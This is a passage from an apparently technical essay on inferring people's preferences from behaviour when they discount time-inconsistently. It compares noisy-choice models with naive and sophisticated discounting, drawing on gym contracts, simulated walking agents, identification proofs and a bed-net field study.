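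Real commitment contracts are harder to interpret than either model suggests. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest, who could choose either $80 for certain or $80 only if they met a target number of gym visits over the next four weeks. The conditional payment can never be better than the certain one, so a soft-optimal member should choose it less than half the time. 64% chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

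The first of these figures is not clear evidence that people know they have self-control problems. When Carrera and colleagues offered participants $80 for going to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, between 27% and 34% chose that contract. About half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less, which makes no sense as a strategy for self-control. Carrera and colleagues attribute much of the demand to errors in valuing the contracts, and suggest that some people may just like to accept offers. When they made participants more aware of their time inconsistency, demand for the contracts to exercise more fell.

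They did find evidence of foresight with a finer measure, the amount people would pay for a small reward per visit. A time-consistent person should value such a reward at roughly what they expect to earn from it. On average, participants valued it more highly, as if each extra visit by their later selves were worth $1.78 to them. Random valuation errors cancel out in this average, but not in a yes-or-no decision about a contract.

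### When is noise good enough?

Treating the bias as noise does little harm when the bias is too weak to change which action is most likely. Suppose exercising has an immediate utility of −12 instead of −16. The plan is then worth −1 − 6 + 10 = 3 before buying, and exercise is worth −12 + 15 = 3 at the gym. The naive agent buys 95% of the time and exercises on 95% of visits. The maximum-entropy observer infers −0.05 for buying and 3 for exercise, when the undiscounted values are −1 and 18. The inferred values are the wrong size, but they rank the three plans correctly.

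This agrees with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a Boltzmann-rational observer finds the right optimal policies as long as the best action stays the most likely. It also agrees with Christiano, who accepts that a simple error model is about right in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it works for designing a city or running a company. The quality of the fit does not show which case applies, because the model reproduces the behaviour exactly whether exercise costs 12 or 16.

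### Noise that always pushes the same way

Someone who explains time inconsistency as noise could drop the assumption that the noise is independent and has no direction. *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows how much this can explain. It starts from an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which about 50% of people chose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one a week in advance, but only about 20% did so on the day. Softmax noise with exponential discounting cannot produce this drop, since an even split in advance implies an even split later.

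Strack and Taubinsky then describe a population that behaves the same way without any time inconsistency. On the day, one person in five feels gorged, and for that person the healthy snack is better by 5. For everyone else, the unhealthy snack is better by 1. Someone who doesn't know in advance how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. Suppose 38% of people don't know and 62% do. In advance, all of the first group and a fifth of the second choose the healthy snack, which is about 50% of people. On the day, only the 20% who feel gorged want it. About 30% of people have therefore switched, all from the healthy snack to the unhealthy one.

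This is a perfectly good explanation, but it relies on a specific claim about appetite. The shocks are large, lopsided and tied to a bodily state, and the observer would have to check whether people really feel that way. With freer assumptions, the method explains too much. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* finds that unrestricted shocks can account for any pattern in when people finish a task, however strong their taste for immediate rewards. (This is *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), a study of choices about when to stop.)

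In the gym example, the same approach would need a shock that lowers the value of exercise from 2 to −1 whenever exercise becomes immediate. A term that averages −3 and appears only at the moment of action is a model of present bias, even if the observer calls it noise. The observer still has to decide whether the −3 is part of what the member wants or part of what keeps the member from acting on it.

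A model can combine noise with time inconsistency, but its noise term cannot account for the inconsistency. The Boltzmann-naive model includes both, and *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) combines an entropy term with time-inconsistent preferences.

### A reward for the act itself

The observer can always keep the standard model by inventing a reward. The gym observer did this by assigning a reward of 0.69 to buying a membership in itself. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a simpler example from the economist Richard Thaler. Most people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but also prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. If the value of an apple can depend on the date in any way, these choices involve no reversal of preference. To find a reversal, the observer must therefore restrict how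 rewards can vary.

Invented rewards often lead to wrong predictions when circumstances change. Suppose the gym starts selling only memberships that commit the buyer to exercise. The inferred rewards give this purchase a value of 0.69 − 1 = −0.31, so the observer expects sales to the naive agent to fall from 73% to 42%. Sales actually stay at 73%, because the agent already planned to exercise. Steinhardt and Evans give a similar example, in which someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. An observer who concludes that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time, but wrongly expects the person to continue with them after a shortcut to the goal appears.

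The observer can respond to each failure by inventing another reward, such as a fondness for strict contracts. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that more tests would always settle the matter. In their example, another smoker, Bob, would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or believes he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in many situations, including hypothetical ones. People who reject it usually do so because of what they know about addiction, which is not in the record of Bob's choices.

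## What is inferred when the later self is modelled as naive or sophisticated?

An observer who knows about temptation can include it in the behavioural model, as Evans and colleagues did for agents who walk around a small town looking for somewhere to eat. Each possible agent has a value for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, an inverse temperature β and a discounting steepness k. Each is also either naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. The observer starts with a flat prior over these features and updates it on the routes the agent takes.

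### How the two agents plan

In their model, an action that lies d steps ahead has the value

Q(s, a, d) = R(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[ Q(s′, a′, d + 1) ]

and the probability of choosing it, as judged from that distance, is

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a, d))

where ∝ means "proportional to". When the agent actually acts, d is 0.

The average in the first equation runs over the next state s′ and the next action a′, so the agent must forecast a′. The naive and sophisticated agents differ only in this forecast. The naive agent uses P(a′ | s′, d + 1), as if the later self would still see the options from today's distance. The sophisticated agent uses P(a′ | s′, 0), the rule the later self will actually follow.

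Suppose a donut is worth 10, a meal at a café is worth 36, and k and β are both 1. The short route to the café passes a donut shop after one step and reaches the café after four. The long route avoids the shop and takes five steps. From home, the donut is worth 10/2 = 5, and the meal is worth 36/5 = 7.2 by the short route and 36/6 = 6 by the long one. At the shop door, the donut is worth 10, while the meal, three steps away, is worth 36/4 = 9.

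| | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of walking past the shop | 90% | 27% |
| Actual chance of walking past it | 27% | 27% |
| Value of the short route | 6.98 | 5.59 |
| Value of the long route | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Chance of taking the long route | 27% | 60% |

With a β of 5, the sophisticated agent takes the long route 99% of the time and the naive agent almost never does.

The naive agent also overestimates how noisy its later choices will be. Consider a choice ten steps away between immediate prizes of 2 and 0. The discounted difference is 2/11, or 0.18, so the naive agent expects to pick the better prize only 55% of the time. When it reaches the choice, it picks the better prize 88% of the time. This seems to be a side effect of applying the same β to discounted values, since the ordinary idea of naivety doesn't imply that people underestimate how carefully they will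 choose.

Both agents average over their later choices without adding any entropy, so this is a self-averaging model. It differs from the maximum-entropy model in its treatment of entropy as well as in its time inconsistency, so we can't attribute every difference in their results to time inconsistency. In the example, the sophisticated agent's choice at the shop door has an entropy of 0.58. If she added half of this to the value of the short route, halving it for the delay, that route would be worth 5.88. She would then have less reason to avoid temptation and would take the long route only 53% of the time. Evans and colleagues' comparisons don't have this problem, because their agent without discounting averages over its later choices in the same way.

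### Alice and Beth go to lunch

The town has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is pleasant now but has bad effects later.

Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest path towards the café but goes into D2 when she reaches it on the way. Without discounting or noise, no ranking of the restaurants explains this route. If she wanted a donut, D1 was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar preferences, takes a longer route to the café that avoids D2. If that route didn't exist, she would either go straight to D1 or, if she valued the café enough, walk past D2 knowing that she could resist.

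An observer who sees only Alice's route concludes that she is either naive or very noisy. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, or she wouldn't have set out for the café. But she can't value it much more, or she would have resisted the donut. The probable pairs of values therefore lie in a band, so the observer learns how the two values are related but not what each one is.

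For Beth, the café values that can explain the long route depend on k. In the short trip above, with the donut still worth 10 and k at 1, a sophisticated agent who chooses without noise takes the long route only if the café is worth between 30 and 40. Below 30, even from home, she values a donut more than reaching the café by the long route. Above 40, she can trust herself to walk past the shop. With k at 2, the range is about 37 to 70. With k at 1/3 or below, no café value explains the long route.

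A false belief could also explain Beth's long route. Suppose the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it. She might then have set out for the noodle shop and ended up at the café. If she was confident that the shop was open, her route is most plausible when she values noodles highly, but if she didn't think it was open, we can't infer anything from her route about how much she values them.

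### Two donuts and one vegetarian lunch

In the next test, the observer sees three routes that the same agent took on slightly different maps. The agent eats at the donut chain twice and at the café once, taking Beth's long route to the café. An observer who only counted visits would conclude that the agent prefers donuts.

Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. The detour is hard to explain unless the agent was avoiding temptation, and an agent who has to avoid donuts may also eat them when no safe route is available, as on the one map of the three with a closed road. The model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise. Because it assumes so much noise, it can predict little about where the agent will eat next.

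A probability of 0.59 is odds of only 1.4 to 1, so the agent's preference is still uncertain after three lunches. The figure also depends on the prior, because noise is the main rival explanation for the detour. Evans and colleagues found that the probability that the agent prefers the café rises above 0.59 as they lower the prior probability of high noise. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every explanation in which the agent prefers donuts needed high noise, and that no explanation in which it prefers the café did. Halving the prior odds of high noise would then double the odds that it prefers the café from 1.4 to 2.9, raising the probability to 0.74. The real effect is presumably smaller. Still, an observer who assumes that people choose carefully will think temptation more likely, given the same record, than one who assumes they are careless.

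### A promise to a friend

A model that allows for time inconsistency does not always recover the agent's preference. In another example from Evans and colleagues, an agent can promise to comment on a friend's paper. Doing the work lowers utility by 1 and then brings a reward of R on each remaining day. Each day of delay after the promise lowers utility by a tiny amount. The agent promises immediately and then does nothing for seven days.

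If we ignore the tiny cost, putting off the work by a day saves k/(1 + k) in discounted effort and loses R/(1 + k) in discounted reward. A naive agent therefore keeps delaying whenever R is less than k. With k at 1 and R at 0.5, the agent never helps, even though it sincerely planned to when it made the promise and prompt help would bring a total reward of 3 for an effort of 1.

An observer who assumes no discounting infers a low R and a lot of noise, since a careful agent would not make a promise and then accept a penalty for not keeping it. An observer who allows for naive discounting infers a higher R, because a steep k can explain the delay. The estimate is still low, though, because we would also expect seven days of inaction from someone who doesn't much care about helping.

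### Would people draw the same conclusions?

Evans and colleagues checked their model against human judges in three experiments because, they argue, people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations.

The first experiment had 120 participants in two groups, one shown Alice's route and the other Beth's. Both groups had already seen two trips suggesting that the agent preferred the café, and knew that the agent had accurate information. Participants rated four explanations for the route from 1 to 3. For Alice, the explanations were that the donut tempted her, she wanted variety, she preferred donuts, or the café was too far away. For Beth, they were that she was avoiding temptation, wanted variety, liked the walk, or wanted to try the noodle shop. The highest-rated explanation was temptation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation for Beth's.

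This is decent evidence that people find the explanation natural. But the earlier trips had already suggested a preference for the café, and none of the four options was a random slip, so the experiment didn't set temptation against noise. (The options came from the commonest answers in a pilot study, where people wrote their own explanations.)

In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's route in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. This time they had seen no earlier trips, and the agent might have false beliefs. Evans and colleagues sorted the explanations into temptation, false belief, preference and other. They compared these with the probability the model gave each route under the matching property, such as the agent believing that D1 had less than a 0.15 chance of being open. The three highest-scoring categories were the same for the people and the model. This is a fairly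 easy test to pass, because there were only four categories and one was "other".

Both people and the model favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over time inconsistency as explanations. The model did so because a naive or sophisticated agent takes these routes only within a narrow range of values, such as 30 to 40 in the short trip. So a single odd route is weak evidence of temptation when other explanations are available.

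In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and judged whether the agent preferred the café or the donut chain. Of these, 54% chose the café, close to the model's 0.59. Evans and colleagues report a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points, which includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, the result was 27 to 23 and the interval should be about twice as wide. The two figures also measure different things, a share of people and a degree of confidence. If every judge had arrived at 0.59 and named the likelier restaurant, all 50 would have chosen the café. The result still counts against the idea that people treat the most frequent choice as the preferred one, since a clear majority should then have chosen the donut chain.

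Agreement with human judges supports the model as an account of how people interpret others, but it is much weaker evidence about what drives real choices, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no true preferences to check. If people are too quick to see temptation in others' behaviour, a model that matches their judgments will reproduce that error. Judges also use knowledge that isn't in the record of actions. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), people read 16 stories about sharing food and inferred a stronger desire when a character took more trouble to eat a food, as inverse planning predicts. But the closeness of the characters' relationship also changed what people inferred about desire and effort. Evans and colleagues themselves call for standards other than human judgment.

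### Simulated people with known preferences

The true preferences are known in a simulation, whereas human judges can't supply them. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) programmed planners with known rewards and biases, and measured how well an observer could recover the rewards. They created the biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Some planners were noisy, short-sighted, optimistic or loss-averse, and others overestimated their control over chance.

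In the main test, each planner acted in 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. The observer saw up to 30 steps at a time and had to identify the planner's reward function from 64 candidates. When the observer knew the bias exactly, inference was more accurate than with a perfectly rational planner for at least one setting of every bias except loss aversion.

Rational planners with different preferences often behave identically, whereas biased planners may not, so a biased planner can reveal more about its preferences. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, a planner that looked seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing about the reward. A planner that looked only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if its reward put enough weight on speed, and the observer gained about half of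 the available information. Chan and colleagues also prove that, in some cases, rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while some irrational behaviour reveals it completely.

The donut example has the same property. If an agent without discounting walks straight to the café, an observer can infer only that the café is worth more than 10. If a careful sophisticated agent with a k of 1 takes the long route, the observer can infer that the café is worth between 30 and 40, but only if they already know k and the agent's type. An observer who has to infer these from the same route loses much of that precision.

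When the observer wrongly assumed that noise was the only source of error, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted planner goes to a nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away. The observer assumes the planner has seen both, and concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. Chan and colleagues call the noisy model Boltzmann-rational, but their model averages over later errors, which makes it the self-averaging model rather than the maximum-entropy one.

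In many cases, the observer did better by assuming the right bias at the wrong strength than by assuming noise. The same was true when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a low discount factor for a planner that actually had a short horizon.

These results say less about naive and sophisticated agents than the list of biases might suggest. Chan and colleagues include a hyperbolic planner, but in their equation a single reward r that arrives after t steps is worth V = r/(1 + krt), which we can rewrite as

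1/V = 1/r + kt

Delaying two such rewards equally adds the same amount to both sides, so their ranking never changes. The planner has a hyperbolic discount curve without the preference reversals that make hyperbolic discounters time-inconsistent. The planner with a short horizon is closer to a naive agent. Its horizon moves forward with it, so tomorrow it will include rewards that it ignores today, and its plan does not account for that.

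### Two systems in one person

Alice's reversals come from the shape of her discounting. An alternative explanation is that two systems with different goals compete for control. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) builds on the psychological theory of an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2. System 2 makes the choices, but incurs a control cost of ψ for each unit of reward system 1 loses.

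A donut gives a utility of 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, and a kale smoothie gives 0 and 1. If the person will eat immediately, kale is worth 1 − ψ after the control cost and the donut is worth −1, so the person chooses kale only if ψ is at most 2. If the snack is for tomorrow, both systems discount it, system 1 more steeply. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the limit on ψ rises to 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 would therefore eat the donut today but order kale for tomorrow.

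Here, system 1 is the part modelled as naive or sophisticated. A naive system 1 expects its own preferences to determine every action from the next step on, while a sophisticated one correctly predicts what the person will do. On a grid with one donut, one smoothie and a ψ of 5, both kinds of agent detour around the donut, but the naive one stays much farther from it. The opposite happens on Evans and colleagues' map, where the naive agent walks straight into temptation.

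A naive system 1 keeps expecting the donut, so each step away from it requires control. The penalty for a step directly away is 3.2 when the donut is one step off and 1.15 when it is three steps off, so keeping a distance is better. A sophisticated system 1 knows that the person will not eat the donut, so it loses nothing if the path is closer. An observer who sees a wide detour can't tell whether the person is naive or sophisticated without first choosing a theory of self-control.

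Peysakhovich then tried to recover the rewards from noisy simulated routes. An observer using a Boltzmann-rational model with the correct discount factors concluded that both kinds of agent liked donuts, because agents who started near the donut ate it. That observer would recommend a donut over nothing, which is a loss by system 2's rewards. Observers with the right two-system model learned that only system 1 liked donuts. An observer who wrongly assumed the agent was sophisticated still ranked its preferences correctly, but one who wrongly assumed it was naive did not. This result comes from one small grid, so it is only a weak reason to prefer the sophisticated model when the agent's type is uncertain.

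Peysakhovich thinks the two-system model has an advantage over hyperbolic models, which leave open whose preferences count when the present and later selves disagree. In the two-system model, only system 2's preferences count. But the observer assumes this at the start rather than inferring it from behaviour.

### Evidence from real people

The closest recent test on human behaviour concerns how far ahead people plan. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, note that standard methods assume soft-optimal planning over the whole future. They instead used several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, and let the mix vary with the situation. They fitted the model to data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway.

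On trips held back for testing, the new model's top prediction was right 64.7% of the time for pedestrians and 71.8% for drivers, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard maximum-entropy method. A method that copied behaviour without inferring any reward was right more often, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. The correlation between the two methods' rewards was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, nearly as high as between repeated runs of a single method. In the gym example, a wrong model of the later self reversed the sign of the inferred rewards. This difference may arise because crossing a road takes at most 30 seconds, which leaves little room for the kind of conflict between present and later preferences that leads people to buy gym memberships they don't use. Because nobody knows the participants' true rewards, the agreement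 could also mean that both methods make the same mistake.

Field evidence on naivety itself is harder to interpret. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) describes an experiment in which few borrowers chose a structured repayment plan, although it helped even those who would not have chosen it. We would expect this if most borrowers were naive about their own impatience. But those borrowers benefited no more if a survey classed them as present-biased, and the survey measure did not predict who chose the plan. The survey could not separate naive from sophisticated borrowers, and such measures have known weaknesses, so naivety remains a possible but unsupported explanation.

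There is better evidence that discounting matters for procrastination. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, tracked people's progress through a long task and found that those who discounted future rewards more steeply tended to procrastinate more. This correlation doesn't show whether they expected to delay. Freeman and Laughren (2024), in *Task completion without commitment*, point out that economists have little experimental evidence on time inconsistency for anything but money, and even less on how inconsistent people expect to be. Some methods assume that agents are naive or that they are sophisticated, rather than inferring which. For example, the method in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* requires sophisticated agents and does not readily extend to naive ones.

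## Can behaviour alone tell noise from time inconsistency?

In economics, data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount would leave only one possible value for it. When rewards can take any value, choices do not identify even the discount factor of an exponential discounter, let alone separate noise from time inconsistency. John Rust proved a version of this in 1994, as did Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. Jaap Abbring, Øystein Daljord and Fedor Iskhakov extend the result to people with present bias in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

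Most of this research uses a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting, called quasi-hyperbolic. A reward now has a weight of 1, and a reward t steps away has a weight of λγ^t. The present-bias factor λ is 1 for an exponential discounter and lower for someone who puts extra weight on the present. (Economists usually write it as β, which would clash with the inverse temperature.)

Suppose a tenant can rent a room for up to four months, and at the start of each month either renews or leaves for good. Leaving and an average month in the room are both worth 0, but both options have taste shocks like those in Rust's bus-engine model. Renewing keeps open the chance of a good month later. A sophisticated tenant with λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 leaves with probability 36% in month 1, 38% in month 2, 42% in month 3 and 50% in month 4.

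An observer who assumes exponential discounting can reproduce these figures exactly with any γ. The choices in month 4 reveal that month's reward for renewing, and so the value of reaching month 4. The observer multiplies this value by the assumed γ, subtracts the result from the log-odds of renewing in month 3, and treats the remainder as the reward for month 3. Repeating the step for earlier months gives:

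| Assumed γ | Reward in month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.31 | 0 |

The true rewards are all 0. The same procedure works for any assumed λ, so every combination of λ and γ has a reward function that fits the behaviour.

### Rewards that stay the same as the end approaches

All three explanations in the table need the reward for renewing to change from month to month. If the observer knows that it doesn't change, they all fail, and the approach of the last month becomes informative. With a constant reward of 0, different tenants leave at these rates:

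| Tenant | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 24.1% | 27.9% | 34.9% | 50% |
| Exponential, γ = 0.45 | 40.0% | 40.4% | 42.3% | 50% |
| Sophisticated, λ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 | 36.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 50% |
| Naive, λ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 | 36.0% | 38.4% | 42.3% | 50% |

In month 3, one future month remains, so behaviour depends only on the product λγ. The last three tenants all have a product of 0.45, so they behave identically then. In month 2, month 4 is two steps away. Its weight is 0.41 for the present-biased tenants but only 0.20 for the exponential tenant with a γ of 0.45, who is therefore more likely to leave.

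The differences are small. Even if everything else were known, an observer would need about 700 tenants before the month 1 gap between the sophisticated tenant and the exponential one with γ = 0.45 reached two standard errors. Telling the sophisticated tenant from the naive one by the same test would take about 80,000.

In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Tsubota (2021) proves that an observer can identify both λ and γ for sophisticated agents when rewards are constant and the horizon is finite. With J possible states, the observer needs at least 3J − 1 periods of data and at least J − 1 pairs of actions or states that give equal rewards. The proof does not cover partly naive agents, because their behaviour depends on forecasts the observer never sees.

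Tsubota tested the method on simulated agents with five possible states over 16 periods. It recovered the rewards accurately but not the discounting. When the true λ was 0.85, the average estimate from 10,000 agents was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.20. A single study of that size could easily produce an estimate of 1, which would mean no present bias.

The tenant's problem has another helpful feature, which is that leaving ends it. Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, call this a terminating action. Dropping out of school is an example. No choices follow a terminating action, so it has no continuation value to work out, and comparing two successive periods cancels the constant rewards. For an exponential tenant, this leaves

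D(t) − D(t + 1) = γ[ log L(t + 2) − log L(t + 1) ]

where D is the log-odds of renewing and L is the probability of leaving, with L set to 1 once the four months are over. For the exponential tenant with γ = 0.9, the formula gives 0.9 in every month. For the sophisticated tenant it gives 0.97 from month 1, 0.93 from month 2 and 0.45 from month 3, so no single discount factor fits.

Wang and colleagues show that the last three periods are enough to identify the discounting and rewards of both sophisticated and naive agents. For sophisticated agents, any four consecutive periods are also enough. For naive agents, the observer needs to see the last period, because choices there reveal the rewards directly. The observer can then work out the agent's forecast of its own later choices, which the agent will not follow.

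All these methods assume that the observer knows the distribution of the taste shocks, which is usually taken to be Gumbel. Shocks with an unrestricted distribution can explain any timing of a task. With constant rewards, the observer can therefore tell time inconsistency from noise, but only if the distribution of the noise is known.

### Events that change only the future

The observer can allow rewards to vary over time if they have a variable that affects the future but not the present reward. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. In an application to margarine purchases, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov assume that a household's enjoyment of one brand doesn't depend on the prices of its rivals. But buying a brand makes the household loyal to it, and today's prices help to predict later ones. If rivals' prices affect the purchase while the brand's own price stays the same, the household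 must be looking ahead, and the size of the effect shows how much weight it gives the future. This test doesn't work for a household already loyal to the brand, because buying it again doesn't change the household's loyalty.

Fang and Wang (2015) used exclusion restrictions to study present bias in mammogram decisions. They claimed that, with enough restrictions, almost all data sets generated by their model would identify λ, γ and the degree of naivety. Many later papers cited this claim. *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) showed that the claim is void and its proof is incorrect.

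Fang and Wang's proof covers only "almost all" data sets, which leaves out any collection of them as thin as a line in a plane. Their model has more equations than unknowns, so the data sets it can generate form a collection that thin, and the proof covers none of them.

Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with two tiny models. One has a single unknown, a, and predicts two measurements that both equal a. The other has two unknowns and predicts three measurements that all equal their sum. The data always determine the unknown in the first model and never determine the separate unknowns in the second, yet Fang and Wang's argument applies to both. This doesn't show that Fang and Wang's estimates were wrong, and Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov think the mammography model may well be identified.

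For sophisticated agents, a sound argument replaces the faulty one. Each exclusion restriction gives a polynomial equation in λ and γ whose coefficients come from the data. Barring special cases, two restrictions leave a finite number of solutions, each with its own reward function. In some simple cases, including one with three periods, there is only one solution.

### Why the two discount factors are hard to separate

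Identification assumes unlimited data, and real samples can be much less informative. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov simulated a three-period problem with a million agents, a λ of 0.8 and a γ of 0.5. They recovered both values from the exact choice probabilities. When they drew 100 random samples, the estimates were spread along a curve on which the product λγ stayed near 0.4, so they could estimate the product fairly well but not λ and γ separately.

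The equations depend mostly on the product λγ, and only one term treats the two factors differently. The weights show why this matters:

| λ | γ | One step away | Two steps away | Three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

A consistently impatient person and a person with present bias can discount the next step by the same amount. To tell them apart, the observer has to measure how they respond to more distant rewards, which usually affect the present choice less.

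Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov conclude that exclusion restrictions are not very good at capturing preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias. They suggest looking instead at whether people will restrict their own later choices, although errors in valuing commitment contracts complicate that evidence. Wang and colleagues describe a later method by Levy and Schiraldi that uses such commitments. It requires an option to commit today to an irreversible action several periods ahead, and few ordinary records of behaviour include one.

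### Bed nets in Odisha

Additional evidence about people's beliefs can help. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, combined such evidence with a field experiment on insecticide-treated bed nets in rural parts of Odisha, an Indian state where malaria is common.

In 2007, a micro-lender offered its clients in 47 villages insecticide-treated nets on credit. The nets needed re-treating after about six months. Under the standard contract, a single net cost 173 rupees, about three and a half days' farm wages, and the owner could pay 15 rupees in cash for each re-treatment. The commitment contract cost 203 rupees and included two re-treatments. Of the 566 households in the analysis, 141 chose the standard contract, 146 chose the commitment contract and the rest bought nothing. After six months, owners re-treated 92% of the nets sold under the commitment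 contract and 36% of those sold under the standard contract. After a year, the figures were 84% and 19%.

Before the sale, interviewers asked people to hold up between zero and ten fingers to show how likely they were to catch malaria with no net, an untreated net and a treated net. Mahajan and colleagues use these beliefs as the excluded variable. Someone who thinks nets work well expects more benefit from owning one later, but presumably doesn't find it any easier to pay for one today.

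The beliefs also help separate naive households from sophisticated ones. The later re-treatment decisions reveal λγ, the weight a household actually gives the next period. The decision to buy depends partly on how the household expects to behave later. A sophisticated household expects to apply λγ again, while a naive one expects to apply γ alone and so overestimates how readily it will re-treat the net.

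Because the observer can't see which type a household is, the method also needs a clue that is related to type but otherwise unrelated to the choices. Mahajan and colleagues used choices about money that looked hypothetical but were partly real, such as 10 rupees in one month or 16 in four months, and then the same sums three months later. About a quarter of respondents showed at least one reversal typical of hyperbolic discounting. Even with this clue, the general method gives only a range for the λ and γ of naive households, so the study assumes that all types share one γ.

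An estimated 36% of households are time-consistent and 64% are time-inconsistent (48% naive and 16% sophisticated). The shared γ is almost 1 over six months. The estimated λ is 0.06 for naive households and 0.16 for sophisticated ones, so a naive household treats 100 rupees of future malaria costs like 6 rupees today. The naive estimate is far below those in other studies that Mahajan and colleagues cite, which put λ at 0.83 to 0.90 for laboratory tasks, 0.55 for gym attendance and 0.40 for job search.

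The split between naive and sophisticated households deserves much less confidence than the narrow published intervals suggest. Mahajan and colleagues borrowed a formula from genetics in which one number, ψ, determines all three shares. A fraction ψ² of households is time-consistent, 2ψ(1 − ψ) is naive and (1 − ψ)² is sophisticated. A time-consistent share of 36% therefore fixes the naive share at 48% and the sophisticated share at 16%, however those households behave. Showing a reversal also turned out to be a weak clue to type, since the estimated sophisticated share is 16.7% among people who showed one and 16.0% among the rest.

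The estimates also depend heavily on the model of rewards. When Mahajan and colleagues removed household characteristics and differences between types from the rewards, γ fell from almost 1 to 0.03. When they assumed that everyone was time-consistent, it fell to 0.01. They argue that the second result supports their preferred model, because fitting a single consistent type to a simulated population of three types also makes γ much too low. This is a reasonable argument against the single-type model. The data show that many households gave later malaria little weight, but they show less clearly whether λ or γ was responsible.

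A household's choice of contract was almost no help in identifying its type. Sophisticated households made up about 8% of buyers under the standard contract and 9% under the commitment contract, and naive households were slightly more likely than sophisticated ones to choose the commitment contract.

Mahajan and colleagues then used the model to predict the effects of different prices and preferences. Doubling the price of re-treatment would raise the number of households that buy nothing by 0.4%, or by 4% if everyone were time-consistent. Without present bias, households would also buy more nets and more re-treatment. Based on the households' own beliefs about malaria, the median household loses an extra 812 rupees, about four times the price of a net, and 4.7 days of work because of present bias. Based on published evidence on how well nets work, the losses are 488 rupees and 2.9 days.

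A naive household that gives future costs a weight of 0.06 values the 812 rupees at only 47, far below the price of a net, so small subsidies might have little effect. This prediction assumes that λ really is that low and that the low weight comes from present bias rather than from something the rewards leave out.

### Knowing exactly how someone discounts

Even an observer who knows a person's discounting exactly may not learn enough to advise them. Skalse and Abate study this case with three models of noisy choice. Besides the Boltzmann-naive model, they define a Boltzmann-resolute model, in which the agent keeps judging actions from the starting point, and a Boltzmann-sophisticated model, in which the agent foresees its change of preference. In the gym example, with β = 1, they behave as follows:

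| Model | Buys a membership | Exercises once a member |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-resolute | 73% | 88% |
| Boltzmann-naive | 73% | 27% |
| Boltzmann-sophisticated | 27% | 27% |

All three agents choose noisily now but assume that their later selves will choose without noise. The sophisticated agent expects to go home from the gym without exercising every time, although it exercises on 27% of visits. If it took these visits into account, it would buy a membership 39% of the time.

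Skalse and Abate assume a finite environment in which every sequence of choices must end. They prove that the behaviour of a Boltzmann-sophisticated agent (Theorem 6) or a Boltzmann-naive one (Theorem 7) determines its rewards only up to the usual unknown constant added to each state's action values. This ambiguity generalises potential shaping. They have no equivalent theorem for the resolute agent, whose choice in a state can depend on when it arrives there.

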